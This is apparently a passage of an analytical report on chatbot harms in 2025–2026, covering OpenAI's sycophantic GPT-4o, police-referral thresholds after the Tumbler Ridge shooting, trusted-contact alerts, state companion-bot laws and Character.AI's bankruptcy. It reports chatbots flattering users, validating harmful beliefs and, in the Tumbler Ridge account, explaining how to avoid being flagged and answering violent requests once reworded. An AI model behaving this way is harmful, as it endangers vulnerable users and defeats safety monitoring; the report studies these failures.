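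This is good evidence that managers felt a conflict between safety and growth, but weaker evidence that safety drove users away. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, including a colder tone, and users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its agreement with their mistakes. ChatGPT's weekly audience also grew by half between October 2025 and September 2026, and nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have grown faster with a more flattering model.

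Meta's data suggest a modest commercial incentive. New users' odds of still using the chatbot in their second week were 8% higher when the share of hearts among their first-day reactions was 10 percentage points higher. This is a correlation, and satisfied people may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back. The versions trained to get more hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, so a model that users like does not always keep them talking.

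Some safety measures, such as OpenAI's safety summaries, seem to reduce a chatbot's popularity very little. Safety and popularity probably conflict most when the quality that users enjoy is also the dangerous one, as with a companion that always takes their side. To measure how much popularity a safer version would lose, a company could randomly assign users to one of two equally warm versions, only one of which disagrees when the user is wrong, and publish the effect on daily use.

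OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Officials said in internal meetings that they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain, according to people briefed on the decision. OpenAI's public announcement, *Retiring GPT‑4o and older models*, says that retiring models lets the company concentrate on the ones most people use. By then only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, but it was available only to subscribers, who had to select it from a menu for each new chat. The figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people would have preferred it, but such low use meant that OpenAI had less to lose by withdrawing the model than it had in August.

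### Disputes over safety staff in 2026

The April release went ahead despite internal objections, so it matters whether employees can still raise them. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate an incident with its AI agents. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said they feared the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing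 openly.

The dispute was about agents and outside monitoring, not ChatGPT's replies to distressed users, and outsiders lack the evidence to decide who is right. But fear among staff could weaken the release process whatever the reason for the dismissals. In April 2025 the only warning from inside the process was a feeling that something was off, and people can easily keep a feeling like that to themselves if speaking up seems risky.

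David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned around the same time. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that releasing products and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) also reports that the company delayed the release of a model over safety concerns.

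Earlier in 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams. The Next Web quotes the company's promise of a "more direct role" in launch decisions. According to the newsletter *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, the safety teams now report to a vice president who answers to the chief research officer. Safety staff may find problems earlier if they work alongside the people training the model, but their boss may be responsible for releasing it on time. Several senior safety leaders have left since 2024, but people leave fast-growing companies for many reasons, so the departures alone are weak evidence of whether managers listened to them.

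### Signs that a safety process can stop a release

An outsider seldom sees the meeting where a company decides to launch a model, but can look for these signs:

- The company can name a release that it delayed, changed or cancelled because of a safety finding, and explain what the finding was. The best example would be a version that users preferred in A/B tests.
- It sets the passing mark before testing and publishes the results against it. If it only promises that each model will be no worse than the last, one bad version can become the standard.
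- It states who can block a launch, who can overrule them, and whether either has targets for growth or release dates.
- Small updates go through the same checks as major ones. OpenAI expected the April update to be "fairly subtle".
- Outside evaluators can question staff and publish what they find without the company's approval.
- After a bad release, the company checks whether the version it restores has the same fault, and reports the answer.

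## Checking whether a detected danger reaches someone who can act

After a chatbot has answered badly, a company may still prevent an injury by noticing the danger and telling someone who can step in. In the formula for harm, this lowers $u$, the share of dangerous cases that nobody interrupts in time. Software can flag the danger, but a person has to act on the flag to prevent the injury.

### From an automated flag to the police

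OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles conversations that suggest violence. Software scans them for warning signs, and trained reviewers read the flagged ones in context, partly because software can wrongly flag fiction or anger as a plan.

| Step | Who acts | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Software | Signals of a possible rule violation or harmful activity |
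| Human review | Trained reviewers | The user has broken the rules or may commit violence |
| Ban | OpenAI | A serious enough violation, which the user can appeal |
| Deeper investigation | OpenAI, with outside experts in difficult cases | Signs of potentially serious harm in the real world |
| Police referral | OpenAI | An "imminent and credible" risk to other people |

OpenAI sets all of these thresholds. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, says that the investigations team and the legal department, which both report to him, define the standards for referrals. Tim Marple, who worked on the investigations team in 2024, objects that the only people checking the safety systems are the ones who make money from them. After a referral, the police apply their own thresholds, and courts may review what the police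 do.

Banning a user doesn't warn anyone outside the company. It also leaves the company unable to monitor the user, who may open a new account or switch to another chatbot.

A company may set a lower threshold for reporting users to police when it is the target of the threat. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five of the threats were in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic gave police identifying information about the users even when its security staff doubted the threats were credible.

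### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to Global News' *Calls for more information on mental health, gun history* (2026), police had visited her several times for mental health reasons and had sometimes taken her into custody for assessment. They had also seized guns from the family home a couple of years earlier, but the guns were returned after a successful court petition (Global News, 2026).

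In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a user's ChatGPT account over scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff debated whether to tell the police, and that company leaders decided the case did not pose a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

OpenAI and the people suing it disagree about how that decision was made. OpenAI says, in CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, that staff considered a referral and concluded that the conversations did not warrant one. People who were at the school allege in lawsuits that the investigations team found a credible threat and recommended calling the police, but that the department responsible for public relations overruled it. Kwon denies that public relations played any part and says it is "absolutely false" that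 the head of that department was involved.

Van Rootselaar then used a second account. OpenAI's software for recognising banned users who return failed to detect her, and the company found the account only after her name became public. The journalist Mark Follman told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, that he had reviewed significant portions of her chat history. He reports that ChatGPT explained why OpenAI had flagged the first account and advised her how to avoid being flagged again. He says it refused some violent requests but answered others after she reworded them slightly. OpenAI has not told him whether its systems ever flagged the second account.

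On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and finally herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

#### What changed afterwards

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa. According to The Logic, ministers said they would legislate if the company did not change its protocols quickly. OpenAI's vice president of global policy replied in a letter that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible (O'Leary, 2026). A user no longer had to mention a target, a method and a time before OpenAI could treat the risk as imminent. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised a direct line to Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

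Sam Altman apologised in April for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). After Follman published his findings in September, the province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code (The Canadian Press, 2026, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). In November, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) described further allegations that the chatbot had given the shooter weapons-related advice. By December, documents filed in the lawsuits had revealed more of the conversations.

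It is still unclear when OpenAI changed its criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in experts to help refine them "several months ago", which could mean before the attack. Global News asked for the date and got no answer. If the criteria changed before the attack, checking old bans against them might have led to a referral in time. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that Solomon said OpenAI would now recheck earlier cases, but the company did not specifically confirm this.

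The wording of the old threshold was probably part of the problem. The shooting came about eight months after the ban, so the danger may not have been imminent in June, in the ordinary sense of the word. The people who decided against a referral could have applied the rule correctly, but the rule was badly suited to someone who might act months later.

### Would a referral have prevented the attack?

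The case is good evidence that institutional factors matter. OpenAI's software detected the danger and people discussed it, but the warning never left the company. Calling the police would not have required retraining the model.

There were technical failures too. The software for recognising banned users missed the second account, and if Follman's report is accurate, the model helped a user get round the safeguards. If the model had refused, or the software had caught the account, OpenAI might have had another chance to act. So the case can't show that institutional factors mattered more than technical ones.

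It is unclear whether a referral to the police would have saved anyone. They had already used their powers under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, and a court had dealt with the family's guns. A report from OpenAI could still have made a difference by telling officers about violent plans they may not have known of. But they would have needed legal grounds to act on it, and any action they took would have had to remain effective for eight months. In the days after the attack, little was known about how Van Rootselaar had obtained the guns she used, so it is hard to say whether another seizure would have stopped her.

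Each uncertain step lowers the chance that the referral would have prevented the attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there was an 80% chance the police would follow up on the referral, a 40% chance they would then find grounds to act, and a 50% chance the effect would last until February. The referral would have had a 16% chance of preventing the attack. A 16% chance of saving eight lives is obviously worth a phone call, but OpenAI did not know in June which flagged users would go on to kill. A rule that led it to report this account would also have led it to report others like it.

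### Finding 120 people among 1.2 billion

The number of false alarms for each real case depends on how rare real plans for violence are. In this example, only the number of users is real. Suppose 120 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are planning violence in a given year, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 108 real cases and raise about 1.2 million false alarms, so only one alarm in about 11,000 would be real.

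The general formula is

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

where $s$ is the share of real cases that the detector catches, $f$ is the share of harmless users it wrongly flags, and $\pi$ is the share of users who are planning violence, here one in ten million. Because $\pi$ is so small, nearly everything depends on $f$. Raising $s$ from 90% to 100% finds 12 more people but does almost nothing about the false alarms, while cutting $f$ to a tenth removes more than a million of them.

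Human review can remove many more false alarms. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of the real cases and wrongly passes on 1% of the false alarms, and a second reviewer does equally well with the cases the first passes on.

| Arrangement | Real cases passed on | False alarms passed on | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector, no review | 108 | 1,200,000 | 0.009% |
| Detector that catches every real case | 120 | 1,200,000 | 0.01% |
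| Detector with a tenth of the false alarms | 108 | 120,000 | 0.09% |
| Original detector, one review | 86 | 12,000 | 0.7% |
| Original detector, two reviews | 69 | 120 | 37% |
| Detector with a tenth of the false alarms, two reviews | 69 | 12 | 85% |

Two reviews turn an unusable list into one the police could use, but they also discard 39 of the 108 real cases. The table's figures are also optimistic, because they depend on the assumption that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both read the same chat, both could mistake a realistic crime novel for a real plan, or miss a real plan presented as a novel.

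Better detection also gives reviewers more time for each case. At ten minutes per alarm, 1.2 million alarms would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time reviewers for a year. With a tenth of the false alarms, 10 reviewers could do the work, or 100 could spend more than an hour and a half on each case. If a company buys detection software but hires no reviewers, nobody reads the alarms. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

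### What is known about OpenAI's referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about one for every 6 million of its 1.2 billion weekly users. The rate could be low because few users are dangerous, reviewers discard most false alarms, or the system misses many real plans. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

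OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, and it cites two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and says investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

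In that case the warning reached people who could act, across a border and through three organisations. It is uncertain whether the man would otherwise have attacked anyone. The lawyer's complaint also matters for judging a threat, because a violent message may mean something different if the chatbot had been encouraging the user than if the user brought up the subject.

OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing the number of false referrals. To estimate how much harm the referrals prevent, researchers could compare cases that barely met the threshold for referral with cases that barely missed it. The users in the two groups should be similar, so a large difference in later violence would probably come from the referrals. Because violence is rare, the comparison might need several years of cases, and the police would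 have to share what they found.

### The costs of reporting too much

Reviewers in the example would read the private conversations of about 1.2 million people who were not planning an attack. After one review, the company would send police 12,000 false referrals. If one in 1,000 of the resulting visits ended with somebody hurt, 12 people would be hurt. If acting on each of the 86 real referrals had the 16% chance of success assumed above, it would prevent about 14 attacks.

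The threshold should therefore depend on what a mistake costs. If acting on a real case does an average amount of good $B$, and acting on a false alarm does harm $C$, the company should act when the probability that the case is real exceeds

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Suppose that reporting a real plan does 99 times as much good as a false report does harm, even allowing for the cases in which the police can do nothing. The company should then report anyone with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. That threshold is far below what most people would call credible, but the list in the example would still need more than one review before the people on it met the threshold on average.

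A milder response does less harm when it is mistaken, so the company can use it on weaker evidence. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause accounts after several such chats. In December 2026, OpenAI announced that it was working with Moonshot, a violence-prevention organisation, on warnings and temporary pauses. These measures give people time to cool down, but they alert nobody else, and a user can ignore a warning or move to another chatbot.

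People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they expect it to lead to a police visit. If half of the 120 users in the example kept their plans to themselves, the detector would find at most 54 of them. Many more people with no violent plans might also keep quiet, and the chatbot would lose the chance to encourage them to get help. A company could estimate this effect by showing a random half of its users a prominent explanation of the referral policy, then comparing how often each half mentions distress.

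The risk that a detected danger goes unreported is especially serious with suicide. OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases to the police in late 2025. Referring even 1% of the roughly 1.2 million weekly users who show suicidal signs would mean 12,000 reports a week, compared with the roughly 15 referrals a week OpenAI made over violence in the third quarter of 2026.

### Trusted contacts and crisis lines

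OpenAI's alternative for adults is to alert someone the user has chosen. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the feature, which began rolling out in May:

1. The user nominates one adult, who has a week to accept.
2. If software detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
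3. Trained people review the case, and aim to do so in under an hour.
4. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message with the general reason and a suggestion to check in. It includes no details of the chat.

Alerting a friend or relative avoids some of the problems with calling the police, because the user has agreed to it in advance and a false alarm may lead only to an awkward phone call. Telling the user first respects their choice, but someone determined to hide a plan could then remove the contact or close the app.

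The main limitation is probably how many people sign up. Suppose that 5% of the users who will reach a crisis have an active contact, the software detects 90% of those crises, and reviewers forward 80% of those detected. If half of the contacts respond in time, and half of those prevent an injury, the feature prevents 0.9% of injuries. Perfect detection would raise this only to 1%. Getting half of the users at risk to sign up would raise it to 9%, but the most isolated people may have nobody to nominate.

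The feature also covers a narrow range of danger. OpenAI's current help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, mentions only suicide and warns that the feature is not an emergency service. The man who has stopped taking his psychiatric medication might become seriously ill without mentioning suicide or threatening anyone, and his sister would not be alerted even if he had nominated her. For teenagers, linked parental accounts fill a similar role. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told linked parents when a teenager has broken its rules on violence, according to Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026).

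A crisis line can help people who have nobody to nominate, but they have to contact it themselves. When ChatGPT displays a hotline number, nobody at the hotline is told that the user is in danger, so even a well-worded message is a recommendation rather than escalation.

Neither the launch announcement nor the help page reports how many people have a trusted contact, how many alerts OpenAI has sent, or what happened next. OpenAI's one-hour target measures only how fast its staff work. A few days after an alert, the company could ask contacts whether they saw the message, reached the person and found a real crisis. To learn whether the alerts prevent injuries, it would need a randomised trial like the one suggested for parental controls, comparing hospital admissions for self-harm.

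## Judging whether laws, lawsuits and age limits reduce harm

OpenAI offers its trusted contacts feature voluntarily and could withdraw it at any time. Legislators, courts and regulators can dictate such choices or impose fines or damages on companies that choose wrongly. They have four main ways of doing this, and judging whether each one reduces harm requires different kinds of evidence.

| Measure | How it could prevent harm | Evidence that it works |
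|---|---|---|
| Liability | A company that has to pay for injuries gains a reason to prevent them | Companies that face lawsuits improve sooner than similar companies that don't, and fewer of their users get hurt |
| Statute | Every company has to meet the same minimum | Chatbots meet the standard only after the law arrives, and injuries fall more where it applies |
| Regulator's inquiry | Officials learn what the company knows and can demand a change | An inquiry uncovers a danger and the company fixes it |
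| Age limit | Minors stop using the product | Few minors get past the limit, few move to something worse, and injuries among minors fall |

Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent injuries. The hypothetical model fix that cost $70 million and prevented 700 injuries cost $100,000 per injury prevented. A company that cared only about money would pay for the fix if each injury would otherwise cost it more than that on average. If only one injury in 20 led to a payment, those payments would have to average more than $2 million. Many families never see the chats and so never sue, which weakens the incentive. The incentive is even weaker for a company close to bankruptcy, because it cannot pay out more than it owns.

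### What the chatbot laws require

New York's law was the first, and took effect on 5 November 2025. Its central section, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), forbids offering an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and for referring the user to a crisis service. Companies must also disclose that the companion is an AI. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

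California's law, SB 243, followed on 1 January 2026. It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time, with exceptions for customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) sets these duties:

- The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human.
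- It must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicidal content, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user to take a break every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.
- From July 2027 it must report each year how many crisis referrals it issued.

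Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

These duties would do little to protect the man who stopped taking his psychiatric medication. He is an adult, he knows he is talking to software, and he has not mentioned suicide. The chatbot could praise his decision every night without the operator breaking any of the rules above.

Some newer laws might cover him. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares 12 states' laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. All 12 require disclosure and a crisis protocol, and several extend the protocol to other dangers, such as severe emotional crises, eating disorders and violence. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also require escalation procedures for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis. Connecticut has perhaps the strictest rule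 for minors. A company may not offer them a companion bot if it could reasonably foresee that the bot is capable of certain harmful interactions, whereas most states require only reasonable preventive measures.

JCOTS counted 16 chatbot laws signed by the end of July and found that many share the same weaknesses. Broad exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots, there is no technical agency to clarify phrases like "reasonable efforts", and attorneys general have few staff available. Most of the extra protections cover only minors, although JCOTS found documented harm among adults too. Several states concentrated on children because a White House executive order had discouraged burdensome state AI laws but exempted child safety.

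*It's Time for Accountability* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that no American federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children. The European Union has a general AI Act, but *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds it unclear how the Act would classify AI companions. On one reading, they would count as general-purpose models and face fewer limits.

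#### Adam's Law

In September 2026 California replaced SB 243's rules for minors with SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Most of its duties begin in July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator must then either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections designed for children. An operator that admits children must assess the risks before releasing a new chatbot, turn off long-term memory by default and submit to independent audits.

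Accounts of the law differ on whether operators must tell parents about a danger. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. As Eichen and Leong read the law, an operator facing a credible and imminent threat can either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. On this reading, an operator that chose the crisis line would comply even if no parent learned of the danger.

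Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it, as the successive official summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) make clear.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Summary of the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Audit reports | Auditors send them to the attorney general within 90 days | The attorney general may request one for cause |
| Public information | The attorney general publishes a yearly report on the audits | No yearly report |
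| General duty | Operators ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of specified harms to minors | Only more specific duties |
| Lawsuits by children | Punitive damages available | No mention of punitive damages |

*A Victory for Children*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, one of the bill's authors, says audit findings go to the attorney general but doesn't mention that the attorney general has to request them. The audits may still catch problems, but the reports the attorney general receives are confidential, so outside researchers will find it hard to use them to judge whether the law works.

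### Checking what chatbots do

Nepal, Heo and colleagues came close to testing compliance in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026). In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. In each, a simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down up to ten suggestions of outside help, and then changed the subject to medieval history.

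All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in their first reply. That is essentially what SB 243 requires. But in at least half of their conversations, eight of the 17 stopped recommending help after the user refused it once. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, compared with 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped sooner.

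A chatbot can be persistent without giving good care. After the subject changed, Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never asked whether the user was safe. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply to a refusal but rarely mentioned outside help. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested which approach makes people more likely to get help. Oregon's law at least addresses this gap by requiring operators to draw on clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot responds when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

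The study tested models through an API, but the laws apply to finished products, so its results do not prove that operators comply. The results also do not show that the laws caused the referrals. OpenAI says ChatGPT was already urging Adam Raine to seek help before any of these laws took effect.

Tests of finished products gave worse results. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a Singapore regulator and the research organisation FAR.AI ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each through public chatbot interfaces. The simulated users were thinking about suicide or planning it. A language model counted the chatbots' harmful behaviours, such as validating a harmful belief or discouraging contact with other people.

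| Chatbot | Harmful behaviours per conversation |
|---|---|
| Companion apps (Character.AI and Replika) | 15.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 |

The counts are approximate because the six experts who reviewed the method checked its definitions but not the model's scoring of the transcripts. The simulated users were also Singaporean, so the study did not test compliance with American law. Still, the apps that legislators most wanted to control did far worse than most general chatbots, months after the New York and California laws took effect.

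### Character.AI from the first lawsuit to the sale

Character.AI lets users create characters and talk to them. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with one of these characters. His mother sued the company late that year, and other families later sued too. The company settled multiple lawsuits in early 2026, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). Dupré wrote in a later article that the amount is undisclosed, so other companies cannot learn from these cases how much they might have to pay for an injury.

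The first lawsuit also prompted several states to investigate. The company eventually stopped offering open-ended chat to users under 18, but a coalition of attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that this was not enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they objected that the limit covers only users the company correctly identifies as minors, that users can get around it, and that it does not apply to a feature called Stories. They also objected that it is voluntary, so a new owner could drop it.

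Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its court papers, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), cite high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" as causes. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that, by the company's own account, the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the lawsuits caused the bankruptcy.

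The states then tried to attach conditions to the sale, including better age checks, the removal of characters that pose as therapists, and a chance for users to delete their data. A draft contract left out all nine conditions, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026). In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) urged the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it knew how the company had built the models, since the company might have had no right to some of the data.

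The company announced on 2 December, in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Both deals need court approval, and the judge is due to hear them on 7 and 8 December.

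Adults will keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company promises not to transfer the accounts or data of users under 18, but it may not know who all of them are. By March 2025 Americans had created 21.6 million accounts, 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18. If minors actually held a fifth of the accounts, another 2.2 million accounts belonging to minors would be labelled as adult and could pass to the buyer.

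Liao and colleagues tested Character.AI in mid-2026, after the settlements and the limit on minors. The legal pressure may have kept some children out of open-ended chats, but the chats were still dangerous. They might have been worse in 2024, though there is no comparable test from that year.

### How well can an age limit work?

An age check can fail by admitting a minor or by treating an adult as a minor, so one accuracy figure is not enough to judge it. The table uses invented error rates for a hypothetical service with 10 million users, one million of them minors.

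| Check | Minors it misses | Adults it treats as minors |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 10% of minors, wrongly flags 5% of adults | 100,000 | 450,000 |
| Stricter version: misses 2%, wrongly flags 15% | 20,000 | 1,350,000 |

The stricter version catches 80,000 more minors but inconveniences 900,000 more adults, some of whom will have to prove their age or leave. Errors will probably be most common around age 18, because a 17-year-old looks and writes much like a 19-year-old.

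Under Adam's Law, phone apps will rely mainly on a signal of the user's age bracket from the operating system. The operating system collects the user's age when someone sets up the account, so the signal can be wrong if that person enters a false age or if a child uses a parent's phone. For users on web browsers, California has proposed rules that would accept methods such as facial analysis and identity documents but not a birthdate the user types in.

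An operator that keeps minors out avoids most of the other duties in Adam's Law. The 100,000 minors who got past the first check would therefore get the adult version, with none of the protections for children. If the operator instead gave those protections to everyone, those minors would still have them, but adults would lose some features.

#### Where excluded minors go

Minors who lose access to one chatbot may use another. If the limit removes a share $c$ of minors, a share $d$ of those move to another service, and that service is $r$ times as dangerous, then

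$$\text{reduction in harm} = c\,(1 - d\,r)$$

Suppose an age limit removes 90% of minors from a chatbot and half of those removed move to another service. If the new service is equally dangerous, total harm falls by 45%. If it is twice as dangerous, harm stays the same, and if it is three times as dangerous, harm rises by 45%.

In tests by Liao and colleagues, companion apps produced about three times as many harmful behaviours as general chatbots did on average. If injuries followed the same pattern, which no one has shown, banning minors from general chatbots would increase harm once more than a third of those excluded moved to companion apps. On the same assumption, banning minors from companion apps would be much safer, because harm would fall by 60% even if everyone excluded switched to a general chatbot.

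There is little evidence on where Character.AI's young users went. Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, citing the popularity of romantic role-play apps, but it doesn't give the number who have. A California Legislature analysis cites an estimate of more than 100 companion apps in use worldwide, so teenagers have plenty of alternatives. Researchers could survey the same teenagers before and after a service closes to them and ask about every chatbot they use.

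### Lawsuits and inquiries still under way

Several cases could affect how much companies expect to pay for an injury. The table draws on JCOTS, Tech Justice Law (2026), CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) and Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026). All the claims are allegations.

| Filed or reported | Who is suing | Defendant | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
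| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character.AI | It used deceptive, addictive design to hook minors |
| March 2026 | Private plaintiff | Google | Gemini drove a man to suicide |
| May 2026 | Pennsylvania's medical board | Character.AI | A character posed as a doctor of psychiatry |
| June 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | They misled consumers into thinking ChatGPT had clinical expertise |
| June 2026 | A mother | OpenAI | ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide |
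| October 2026 | Three sets of plaintiffs | OpenAI | ChatGPT caused a 15-year-old's death and two cases of psychosis |
| November 2026 | Private plaintiff | Google | Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide |

One of the October cases against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide after about three months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. OpenAI attributes Adam Raine's death to earlier risk factors, but if the lawyers are right, it could not easily do the same for Habib's. However, the police may have missed a cause, and the lack of another explanation does not prove that the chatbot was responsible.

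A trial could also make internal emails and test results public. If the case settles, the family may receive compensation without the public learning any more about what went wrong.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, can demand information without waiting for an injured person to sue. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they evaluate the safety of companion chatbots and limit harm to children. The companies' answers would be most useful if they revealed a danger that managers had known about and done nothing to address. The number of documents the agency collects is not a measure of whether people are safer.

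### Did legal pressure produce the safeguards?

More than one explanation for OpenAI's model update fits the dates. The Raine family sued in August 2025. OpenAI released its improved model on 3 October, and California's governor signed SB 243 ten days later. The law could therefore have influenced the update only if the company expected it to pass. The lawsuit came early enough to have had an influence, but the update drew on the work of many clinicians, and OpenAI's leaders had been receiving worrying emails since March, so some of the work probably began before the suit.

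OpenAI also supported Adam's Law. It already offered parental controls and notified linked parents about some dangers, so parts of the law may require little new from it. Such a law can still prevent harm by forcing less careful rivals to add similar safeguards, or by stopping OpenAI from dropping its own later. Companies do drop safeguards, and Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a finding that large AI companies have followed only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

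To separate legal pressure from other causes, researchers would need dated internal plans and a comparison of companies that were sued with companies that weren't. If a company had scheduled a safeguard before anyone sued, the lawsuit might only have brought it forward. If companies that weren't sued improved just as quickly, publicity or better training methods would be a more likely explanation. According to Transluce, the newest models from several companies reinforce delusions much less often than older ones did. That is some reason to doubt that a single lawsuit or state law explains the trend.

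### Objections to the laws

Age checks can require companies to collect more information about the children they are trying to protect. This is a risk because, as the sale of Character.AI shows, intimate records can outlast the company that promised to protect them. The states argue that some chat histories contain enough detail about a person's job, home and location to make anonymity impossible. A signal that gives only an age bracket reveals less than an identity document, and California's proposed rules would also allow cryptographic methods that reveal only whether a user is a minor. Neither method protects the chats themselves, which need separate limits on storage and sale.

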